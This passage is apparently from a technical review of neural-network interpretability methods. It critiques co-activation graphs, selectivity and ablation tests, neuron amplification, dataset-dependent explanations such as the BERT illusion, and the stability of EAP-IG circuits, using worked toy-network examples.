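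The country modules were fairly specific. Ablating them left accuracy at 100 per cent on verbs and on questions about other countries or facts, and at 93 per cent on translation. Ablating the verb modules lowered accuracy to between 63 and 73 per cent on all three tasks, so those modules evidently affected much more than the verbs they were supposed to represent.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are small and that they chose the modules partly by hand, though they expect a simple algorithm could choose them. They also found in preliminary experiments that ablating the frequently active features made the model's output incoherent. Step 4 therefore excludes features that the model needs, to make the modules easier to interpret.

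The experiments are good evidence that some of the modules affect the model's answers. They are much weaker evidence about the links between features within a module, because the researchers changed all of a module's features together. Changing a module could control the model well even if its features never affect one another.

### Granular Concept Circuits

One way to address this is to test each connection before adding it. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) does this in image classifiers, using one score based on an intervention and another based on co-activation. The components are channels in convolutional networks and neurons in vision transformers.

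The method starts from a single image. Every channel whose activation on that image is in the top 1 per cent of its activations across the dataset becomes the root of its own circuit. To extend a circuit from a source channel to the next layer, the method calculates two scores for each possible target.

The neuron sensitivity score measures how much the target depends on the source. The method sets the source to zero and records how far each channel in the next layer falls, counting any rise as zero. It then divides each fall by the total fall. If three channels fall by 6, 3 and 1 and a fourth rises by 2, their scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

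The semantic flow score measures whether the two channels respond to the same images:

S = (number of top images shared by source and target) / (number of top images for the source).

If two channels each have 50 top images and share 20 of them, their semantic flow score is 0.4. The method connects the channels if this score is above average and their sensitivity score is exceptionally high for that layer. It then repeats the process from each new channel until it finds no more connections. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in the classifier ResNet-50, including ones that the researchers labelled as sky, flags and a clock.

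Both scores exclude connections that could matter. Counting rises as zero omits every connection through which one channel suppresses another. In InceptionV1, such connections keep curve detectors from responding to curves with the opposite orientation. The semantic flow score removes connections between channels that respond to different things, which Kwon and colleagues regard as spurious. But InceptionV1 passes its car signal to units that mostly respond to dogs. A car unit and a dog unit would share few top images, so the method would probably remove the connection between them even though the network uses it.

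In the main test, the researchers ablated the circuits found for 100 images and measured the network's raw score for the class. Averaged over four convolutional networks, the score started at 18.2. It fell by 8.6 when they ablated the circuits, by 2.4 when they ablated the same number of random channels, and by 1.6 for the same number of channels outside the circuits. The circuits clearly contain important channels, but their roots are channels that respond unusually strongly to the image, and a random channel may hardly respond to it at all. Ablating equally active channels from outside the circuits would show how much the two connection scores add beyond selecting active channels.

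Kwon and colleagues also removed individual connections in the last block of ResNet-50, starting with the highest sensitivity scores, and the network's performance fell. A gradient-based method did slightly better on this test, but it finds one circuit for a whole class instead of one for each concept.

In a survey of 33 people, more than 90 per cent found the connections appropriate. This shows the circuits make sense to people, but the semantic flow score had already removed connections between channels with dissimilar images. The researchers acknowledge that some strong connections remain hard to interpret and that one concept may be spread over several circuits.

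### Components with a common cause

A more basic weakness of a graph built from co-activation alone is that it doesn't show whether one component drives another. Two components can also activate together because both respond to the same part of the input, or because they respond to different things that often appear in the same inputs. For example, recipes often mention both ovens and temperatures, so a feature for ovens and a feature for temperatures would co-activate on recipes even if the model never combined them.

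The network with four hidden units shows how misleading this can be. Both h1 and h4 have an activation of 1 on input P and 0 on input Q, so their correlation is 1. Their PMI is log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = 1, the highest possible for two components that are each active half the time. But neither feeds the other, and h4 has no effect on the output. Their activations match because both compute ReLU(x1).

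Unit h3 contributes the most to the answer "P" but has no links in the graph. It is active on both inputs, so its PMI with every other unit is 0, and its correlation with them is undefined because its activation never changes. The graph's only link is between h1 and h4.

Ablating the whole module would not reveal the mistake. Removing h1 and h4 lowers the output on P from 3 to 2, which is no longer above the cut-off, so the answer changes. All of that effect comes from h1, but the researcher would have to ablate the two units separately to find this out.

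As with the football neuron that looked like a French one, different data sometimes solves the problem, but more data of the same kind does not. Texts that mention ovens without temperatures, and temperatures without ovens, would separate those two features. No input can separate h1 from h4, because they compute the same function.

### Features of the data and features of the model

A broader version of this objection applies to any method that looks for structure in recorded activations without considering how the network uses them. It applies to SAEs, and therefore to modules built from SAE features. The argument has three premises.

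1. **Activations inherit structure from the data.** Suppose a network takes two numbers, and in the dataset the second is always the square of the first. The inputs then lie on a curve. The network may treat the numbers as unrelated, but its activations will still reflect the curve.
2. **The network uses only some of this structure.** What it uses depends on its later weights. For example, ten neurons might together approximate a function such as x², with later layers reading only one weighted sum of their outputs. The ten activations can vary in other ways that have no effect on anything.
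3. **The activations alone do not show which part the network uses.** Two networks could have identical activations in one layer and read different things from them in the next.

A method that uses only those activations may therefore find features of the data instead of features of the model, which are the quantities the network's computation depends on.

Training an SAE to use few features can make this worse. Suppose a model represents language and topic separately, with one direction each for French, English, football and cooking. The directions are at right angles and have length 1, and later layers use the language and the topic independently. A French text about football activates two of these directions, so representing them as separate features gives a penalty of 2 under the SAE's penalty on total activation. A single "French football" feature could represent the same vector with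 an activation of √2, reducing the penalty to about 1.41. With four combined features, one for each pair of language and topic, the SAE reconstructs every text perfectly with a lower penalty, but it misses the two separate variables that the model uses.

Several replies weaken the conclusion, but they don't remove the problem. The most direct is that researchers can intervene on a feature and check whether the output changes as expected. The experiments on Gemma did this, so it would be wrong to dismiss the country modules as mere patterns in the data. But a feature that only roughly matches the one the model uses could also pass this test. For example, intervening on "French football" would change the output even though the model has no such unit of computation.

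Another reply is that a feature can be useful even if the model divides up the information differently. Someone who wants to know whether a model has recognised French text about football may not care whether it represents this with one variable or two. This is reasonable for finding out what information the model contains, but less so for drawing its circuit, because the choice of components determines which connections appear.

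Researchers could also compare activations from several layers, but an unused pattern can persist from one layer to the next. If an early layer marks a token as a country in the residual stream and nothing later uses the mark, the SAEs in successive layers may each learn a feature for it. Those features would be highly correlated, and step 3 of the method used on Gemma would link them into a chain across the layers, although the chain performs no computation.

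Activations are still a sensible place to look for candidate circuits, because a layer's activations contain everything that later layers receive, except what bypasses that layer. But researchers also need evidence from weights, gradients or interventions to show that the network uses what they find.

### Evidence from single-cell models

Two studies of biological models seem to suggest that co-activation is a better guide to causation than these objections imply. Geneformer is a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million individual cells, with genes in place of words. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and calculated PMI between features over about four million gene positions. The Leiden algorithm sorted the features into 141 modules,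 6 to 12 per layer. The first layer's modules corresponded to processes such as cell division, metabolism and immune signalling.

The biological labels do not show that the modules are part of the model's computation. Genes involved in the same process tend to be active in the same cells, so modules that only reflected the data could have the same labels. Running the same analysis on the original gene measurements would show how much of the grouping was already in the data.

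Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, then looked for causal connections. He ablated 120 features one at a time and measured how every feature in later layers changed, using 200 cells. Between 91 and 95 per cent of the features affected by ablation were also targets in the co-activation graph. He concludes that this agreement validates both methods.

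However, the co-activation graph's targets included nearly every feature in each layer. In layer 5, for example, 4,101 of the 4,576 features ever active were targets. On average, 89.6 per cent (4,101 / 4,576) of any random selection of those features would therefore also be targets. The table gives the same calculation for all three pairs of layers.

| Layers | Causal targets | Co-activation targets | Active features in the later layer | Observed overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
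|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,113 | 4,101 | 4,576 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 996 | 4,369 | 4,598 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 881 | 4,205 | 4,580 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

The observed overlap is almost exactly what chance would produce. The largest difference, for layers 0 to 5, is about 11 features, or 1.2 standard deviations. The result is no real evidence that co-activation identifies causal targets. It also does not show that co-activation fails to identify them, because a list that includes about 90 per cent or more of a layer can hardly distinguish one feature from another.

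The two methods also shared no source features in this comparison, so it could not show whether they agree on any individual connection. A better test would use the same source features for both methods, rank each source's possible targets by PMI, and measure whether ablating the source affects the highest-ranked targets more than the rest.

Even if that test succeeded, co-activation would still leave out much of what a description of a circuit needs. PMI and correlation are symmetric, so they give the same value whichever component comes first. The order of the layers shows which component could affect the other, but not whether it does. PMI and correlation also provide little information about the size of an effect. For example, the correlation is 1 whether one component's activation is always a thousandth of another's or always a thousand times as large.

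Two units can be positively correlated even when one suppresses the other. Suppose that, for a positive input x, units s and c both output x, and a later unit t outputs ReLU(3c − s). Then t is always 2x, so its correlation with s is 1. But s suppresses t, and removing s raises t from 2x to 3x.

Suppression of this kind seems to be fairly common in Geneformer. In about 20 per cent of the causal connections that Kendiukhov found, ablating the source raised the target's activation, so the source had been suppressing it. Ablation lowered the target's activation in the other 80 per cent, where the source had been supporting it. (The paper calls these supporting connections inhibitory, which reverses the usual meaning.)

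## Whether an active component causes the output

Two components can activate together without either affecting the other, and a component can be active on one kind of input without affecting the network's output. Researchers who explain a behaviour by the components active during it are inferring that those components help cause it.

1. The component is more active on inputs of type T than on other inputs.
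2. Its activation therefore carries information about whether an input is of type T.
3. The network's output on inputs of type T therefore depends on the component.

If a component activates differently on different types of input, and the difference is not a sampling error, then its activation carries information about the input type. Someone who saw only the activation could guess the type better than chance. Showing that the component causes the output requires further evidence, because later parts of the network might not use that information.

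### Ablating the four hidden units

In the network with four hidden units, the output is y = h1 − h2 + 2·h3, and the network classifies the input as P when y exceeds 2. On input P, y is normally 3. The table shows y on P after changing one unit. The averages are over P and Q.

| Unit changed | Set to zero | Set to its average | Set to its value on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 (answer changes) | 2.5 | 2 (answer changes) |
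| h2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 (answer changes) |
| h3 | 1 (answer changes) | 3 | 3 |
| h4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unit h4 is active on P and silent on Q, so it satisfies the first two statements, but changing it never affects y. Unit h3 is equally active on both inputs, yet setting it to zero does more damage than any other change. Selecting units whose activity differs between P and Q would therefore include h4 and exclude h3.

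The result also depends on the type of ablation. Setting h1 or h3 to zero changes the answer, but setting either to its average does not. The average of h3 equals its actual value, so this replacement cannot reveal its effect. Setting h1 to its average lowers y to 2.5, which a researcher would miss if they only counted correct answers instead of measuring y.

Each ablation is suited to a different purpose. Unit h3 adds 2 to y on both inputs, and y cannot reach the cut-off without it. A circuit that produces the answer "P" on its own must therefore include h3. But h3 does not explain why the network treats P and Q differently. Patching in values from Q shows that h1 and h2 cause the difference, even though h2 is inactive on P.

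### The dispute over class-selective units

In 2018, researchers began to argue about whether selective units matter in real image classifiers. They measured selectivity with an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has an index of 4/8, or 0.5. In a ReLU network, the index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In the small network, h1, h2 and h4 have an index of 1, and h3 has an index of 0.

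Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared this index with the damage from ablation. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They ablated one unit at a time by setting it to zero, treating each channel of a convolutional network as a unit, and measured how much the loss on test data rose.

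A unit's selectivity did not reliably predict how much damage ablating it would do. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean that ablating more selective units always did more damage. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, ablating selective units was no more harmful than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading, and that such units might even make a network worse.

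Depth partly explains the negative correlation. Selectivity rises from early to late layers while the damage from ablation falls, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When the researchers analysed the layers separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early ones. In the later layers, selectivity did not predict damage.

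Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected to judging a unit by how much its removal lowers accuracy averaged over all classes. They studied AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and 15 per cent on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 per cent. The average barely changes in such cases because, with 365 classes, even a 50-point drop on one class lowers it by only 0.14 points.

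Their results confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it damages overall accuracy. However, removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the class harmed most. This second result is closer to the evidence needed for activation sampling, because the third statement is about the output on type T, not on every input.

The largest drop among 365 classes can overstate a unit's effect, though, because accuracy on some classes may fall by chance. Suppose ablating a unit randomly changed whether the network was right on 10 per cent of the images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. With the study's 200 test images per class, accuracy on the worst-hit class would still typically fall by 6 or 7 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain part of the finding that ablating more than half of the units in one layer caused a drop above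 10 per cent on some class, but not the much larger drops from ablating the bed and waterfall units, which occurred on classes that matched the images exciting those units.

The researchers also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 per cent on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect. This shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units, but not that selectivity would have identified them, because the researchers chose them by the damage their removal caused.

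Removing a unit also does not always do the most damage to its preferred class, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in their review of the experiments in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They also cite studies in which selectivity did predict damage. In one, ablating units tuned to the orientation of edges harmed image classification more than ablating less tuned units. Another found a similar pattern for linguistic features in language models. Morcos and colleagues had tested only selectivity for whole classes, so whether selectivity predicts damage may depend on what the units are selective for.

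### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it learned to work with. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need selective units in the first place, so they changed the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity).

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For each value of α, 20 copies of a network were trained from different starting weights. The table shows the results of reducing selectivity in three convolutional networks.

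| Network and images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | 0.5 points lower |
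| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | about 1 point lower |

Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly at the smallest increase tested, and to about 25 per cent at α = 5.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving class information from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, the researchers searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, that maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not merely moved into combinations. In the last two, the maximum hardly changed, and combinations of units still separated the classes even when single units were unselective.

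These experiments show that an image classifier can work well with little selectivity in its units. An ordinary classifier may still use its selective units, because training with the penalty produces a different network with different weights. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning during the first epochs (passes through the training data).

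### Transistors that seemed specific to one game

When researchers ablate part of a neural network, they usually have no independent knowledge of what that part does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

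"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first tested a simulated chip by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. A neuroscientist who found such a pattern in a brain might conclude that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, one of the games.

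But no transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. The transistors form general circuits, such as adders, that every program can use. A transistor might, for example, matter only when an addition carries a digit in a certain position. If Donkey Kong performs such an addition while starting and the other two games do not, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. Donkey Kong does then depend on the transistor, but testing different games could give the transistor a different label.

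The same thing happens in the four-unit network. Setting h3 to zero changes the answer on P. On Q, it lowers y from 1 to −1, but the answer is still "not P". Ablation therefore makes h3 appear specific to P, although h3 computes the same sum and has the same activation on both inputs.

Recordings were misleading in a different way. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as if it were a neuron firing, and compared how often each transistor switched with the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched much more often at certain brightness levels, but none of the five they present in detail is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suspect the pattern arose because both brightness and transistor activity changed between stages of the game.

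"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used the timing of activity in different parts of a chip to infer which parts influence each other. The method correctly showed that the instruction decoder affects the status bits. But when the chip ran the game Pitfall, the method missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the other registers.

The study is a limited guide to neural networks. Engineers designed the chip with little redundancy, and nearly half of its transistors were essential to every game, whereas removing one unit from an image classifier usually changes overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Jonas and Kording advise caution in generalising from processors to brains. Their point about lesions still applies to neural networks, because it depends on how the researcher chooses the behaviours to compare, not on what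 the system is made of. They suggest tests that isolate a single operation, such as having the processor repeat the same calculation at every step. For a language model, prompts that differ only in whether an addition carries a digit would come closer to such a test than comparing mathematics with poetry.

### Amplifying language neurons

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a component, while amplification tests whether raising the component's activation is enough to produce the behaviour. In 2025, two groups applied the amplification test to language neurons they had selected with LAPE, the entropy method based on activation probabilities.

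In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, researchers gave models incomplete factual sentences and compared the answer's probability in the original language with its probability in a target language. They then fixed the target language's neurons at the highest averages they had reached on sentences in that language. On average, this shifted the probabilities towards the target language for about 92 per cent of sentences.

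That figure counts any shift, however small, so an intervention with random effects would score about 50 per cent. Shifts from Indonesian to Malay, a very similar language, scored only 48 per cent in a Qwen model and 57 per cent in a Gemma model. Setting the Gemma model's English neurons to zero, which would seem to suppress them, shifted every Indonesian sentence towards English, just as amplifying them did. This is probably because these neurons are usually slightly negative on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises them. When the researchers set the neurons to their 10th-percentile value instead, only 10 per cent of sentences shifted towards English.

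Amplifying neurons that can change the language of an answer did little to improve its accuracy. The researchers tested six models on one set of knowledge questions and two sets of common-sense reasoning problems. Amplifying the neurons for the test's language changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and test. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by 1.4 to 7.2 points on the reasoning tests and had little effect on the knowledge questions.

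The difference is clearer in translation from English. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target language | Prompt names the language | Before amplification | After amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | no | 1.1 | 25.0 |
| Indonesian | yes | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| French | no | 13.8 | 28.2 |
| French | yes | 27.2 | 27.1 |

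When the prompt doesn't name the language to use, amplifying these neurons evidently supplies that information. When the prompt does name it, amplification adds little, and in the larger Gemma 2 model it lowered the French score from 41.9 to 37.7. So the third statement is true of these neurons if "output" means the choice of language, but there is much less evidence that amplifying them improves how well the model uses that language.

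*Language Arithmetics* reports a harder test, in which the model had to produce whole answers in the target language. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in 21 languages. When they added the target language's average activations to the neurons for that language, the model answered in it 43 per cent of the time. Also switching off the neurons for the question's language raised this to 55 per cent. The method worked better for languages that are common in training data, such as Chinese and German.

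Amplifying a component can change the output without showing what the component does on ordinary inputs. On Q, the small network has y = 1. Raising h1 to 1, its value on P, increases y only to 2, and the answer stays the same. Raising h1 to 2, above its value on either input, increases y to 3 and changes the answer to "P". Raising h3 to 2 does the same, although h3 does not distinguish between P and Q. Amplifying a component only to values it reaches naturally therefore gives stronger evidence, and amplifying other components by the same amount would help show whether the effect is specific to that component.

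### Descriptions and effects of SAE features

SAE features pose a similar problem, because researchers usually name them by looking at the inputs that activate them most. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that the network's activations contain information about it, which is all that selectivity supports. The fifth level, that the network uses the feature, requires an intervention that changes behaviour by the proposed route. At the highest level, the explanation must also correctly predict the results of interventions that the researcher did not use to develop it.

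It can be easy to find a convincing description of a component even when the component has no function. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2021 experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a unit. They found a pattern for 80 per cent of the units and 82 per cent of directions chosen at random, but for only 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. The sentences that most activate a random direction have something in common because similar sentences have similar activations, but the network might not use that direction for anything.

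A feature can also have an effect that its description doesn't suggest. The survey describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a feature that activates on words beginning with S, but not on "short". A different feature activates on "short" and appears to represent that particular word. When the model had to name the word's first letter, ablating this second feature lowered the score for the correct letter, relative to the others, by more than 6. Ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Someone looking for the model's knowledge of first letters would naturally choose the feature for S, but the effect on this word came from a feature whose description doesn't mention spelling.

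In the opposite case, a feature matches a concept but has no effect. One study in the survey searched a published SAE for GPT-2 Small for features that pointed in roughly the same direction as known concepts. It found matches for 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven matching features had no causal effect. Seven matches are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

### Backup components

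Since h4 has no connection to the output, it is reasonable to conclude that the network does not use it when ablating it changes nothing. In a larger network, ablating a component may change nothing even if the network uses it, because another component may do the same job.

The simplest case is redundancy, where several active components carry the same information. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some features were present in several units, which made the network more robust to ablation. Removing one such unit has little effect even if the network relies on the information. Redundancy may account for part of the dispute over selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that a follow-up to the work of Morcos and colleagues confirmed their result for single units, but that removing several units together suggested selectivity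 was mildly beneficial.

Training can encourage redundancy. Many developers use dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step, so a network does better if it does not depend on any single unit. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout rates of 10 to 30 per cent and found that removing up to that share of units hardly affected accuracy on the training data. They suggest that a network can do this by copying information to just enough units to tolerate the expected dropout.

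Backup behaviour is harder to detect, because the second component does little or nothing until the first is removed. For example, in the network with units a to d, which showed how pruning can switch on silent units, the output of 1 came entirely from b and c. Removing b activated d, so the output stayed at 1.

Researchers can measure the effect of removing b in two ways. If they let d change in response, the output stays at 1, so the total effect is zero. If they hold d at its original value of 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the direct effect is 1. The total effect shows whether the network could produce the same output without b, while the direct effect shows what b contributed on this input. A researcher who measures only the total effect could wrongly conclude that b contributed nothing.

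Removing b and d together would also reveal the backup, but testing every combination is impractical because a network with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs. Activation records help find redundant components, which tend to be active on the same inputs, but not a backup like d, which is inactive when the network runs normally. A better approach is to record activations again after removing b and look for components that have become more active.

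*Language Arithmetics* switched off the neurons for one widely used language after another, and the models began to answer in the next most probable language. The paper calls this "fallback", but it differs from a true backup, in which another component preserves the original output. Here the output changed, so the ablation did not hide the neurons' effect.

### Using activation records to choose what to test

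A researcher can still use activation records just to choose which components to test, since collecting them takes little compute. If the researcher then ablates every component on the list, including h4 only adds one unnecessary test. There is also evidence that such lists are better than chance. The neurons that Tang and colleagues selected for Chinese affected the model's Chinese answers far more than random neurons did.

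This deals well with components that are active but have no effect, but it misses components that have an effect without being selective, such as h3, because nobody will test them. To estimate how many there are, a researcher can also ablate a random sample of the components that the method rejected. Suppose a network has 10,000 components, the method selects 100, and 2 out of 200 randomly chosen rejects turn out to affect the output. Then about 1 per cent of the 9,900 rejects probably do, or 99 components, about as many as the method selected. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 350. Even a rough estimate would show whether the selected components were likely to include most of the mechanism.

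Researchers can also estimate a unit's importance from its weights, which requires no inputs. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted how much removing the unit would damage both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-hit class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* also reports that a unit's incoming weights indicate its importance. In the four-unit network, h3 has the largest sum of incoming weights, 2, so this method would rank it first. The method could not separate h1 from h4, which have identical incoming weights, but their outgoing weights, 1 and 0, would distinguish them. In a deeper network, a unit's outgoing weights show only what it can pass to the next layer, so the researcher would still have to ablate the unit to find out whether the output depends on it.

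## How the findings change with the dataset

Activation records and ablation tests describe a network's behaviour on the inputs the researcher chose. With different inputs, a component may appear to represent something else, or may no longer qualify as selective or as part of the circuit.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem early and clearly in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through BERT: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces for a marker placed before the text. Researchers often use these numbers as a summary of the sentence. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten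 sentences in each collection that activated it most. The table describes the examples they give for neuron 221.

| Collection | Sentences | What the top examples have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | they ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | they report historical events and begin with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | a character takes out an object |

A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a convincing explanation of the neuron, and a different one each time.

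Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. That average may come from a small number of neurons, because the published counts add up to only 25 sets of sentences for neurons. Within a single collection, the patterns were fairly strong. When people found one, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences. This is the same experiment in which people found patterns for most neurons, and about as often for random directions.

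Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes.

- **The collections differ.** A simple linear classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection most sentences came from. The sentences that most activate a neuron therefore come from a different region of BERT's activations in each collection.
- **Similar sentences have similar activations.** The top sentences for a neuron may be neighbours that share a topic, even if the neuron does not track that topic. The researchers' measure of this effect was higher for neurons with a pattern than for those without, but both scores were close to zero (0.026 and 0.010, where 1 is the maximum), so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect.
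- **People see patterns too readily.** One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set of sentences, and another found 1.6.

### Looking beyond the strongest activations

Looking only at the strongest activations makes these problems worse. A neuron's top ten Quora questions are only 0.006 per cent of the collection and tend to be unusual. The 1 per cent of questions least like the rest filled 48 per cent of top-ten places, so many neurons appeared to respond to the same few questions. The illusion persisted after the researchers removed these outliers. Every neuron also has a top ten in every collection, even if nothing there activates it strongly. When the researchers compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two collections, the two ranges overlapped only 38 per cent of the time.

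To study the whole range of activations, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation and divided them into five equal groups. They checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. In any single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed one in all four collections, so most trends were specific to some of the text. But if trends in different collections were unrelated, only about 0.5 per cent of pairs would show one in all four, so some neurons seem to respond to the same thing across collections.

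Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, describe learned features using examples from the whole range of each feature's activations. They sort the activations into 20 groups and draw 100 examples, giving each activation in a group of n a weight of 1/n^0.9. The first example is then only about twice as likely to come from a group of 10,000 weak activations as from a group of 10 strong ones. This shows whether a feature's weaker activations fit the description suggested by its strongest, but not how the feature responds to text missing from the dataset. They also describe some features from the model's weights, which largely avoids the need for a dataset but works best for features that respond to particular words regardless of context.

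A larger sample helps when the concept is rare. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a neuron's measured match to a concept could be from its true match. One common measure, AUROC, is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random image with the concept than on one without it. With n images, of which a share ρ show the concept, the error is at most

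r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2·n·ρ·(1 − ρ)) )

with probability 1 − δ. To choose among several concepts, the researcher divides δ by their number. With 10,000 images, 1,000 candidate concepts and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.11 if each concept appears in 5 per cent of images. If each appears in 0.1 per cent, the limit is 0.73, which is useless for a measure that gives 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to the concept. These are worst-case limits, and they assume that the images are a random sample of the images the researcher cares about. A guarantee based on Quora questions would not apply to novels.

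### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

Similar problems affect whole circuits. Much of the evidence concerns edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching every connection without testing each one separately. Even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output.

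Each prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", has a "corrupted" partner that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". The score for a connection from component u to component v is

(z′_u − z_u) · (average of ∂L/∂v over m blends of the two prompts).

Here z_u and z′_u are u's activations on the original and corrupted prompts, and ∂L/∂v measures how the model's loss changes when v's input changes slightly. Using several blends, typically five, avoids missing a connection whose gradient is zero on the original prompt. The researcher averages the scores over many prompts and builds the circuit from the connections with the largest scores, positive or negative.

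### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much these circuits change in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years with a later year. In the bootstrap test, they drew at random, with replacement, from the original dataset to make 100 new ones, and found a circuit for each. They also ran tests with new datasets of the same kind and with paraphrased prompts.

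The researchers compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is 1 minus the Jaccard distance, so identical circuits score 1. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The overall averages are not fully comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. The last two columns therefore cover only the five model-task combinations that have published figures for all three tests.

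| What changed | Jaccard, all results | Jaccard, same five | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while the exact connections depend on the sample. The ranking is odd, however, because a new dataset should normally change the result at least as much as a resample of the same size. Circuit error also differed greatly between the tests, so the tests may have differed in some other way, such as the amount of data.

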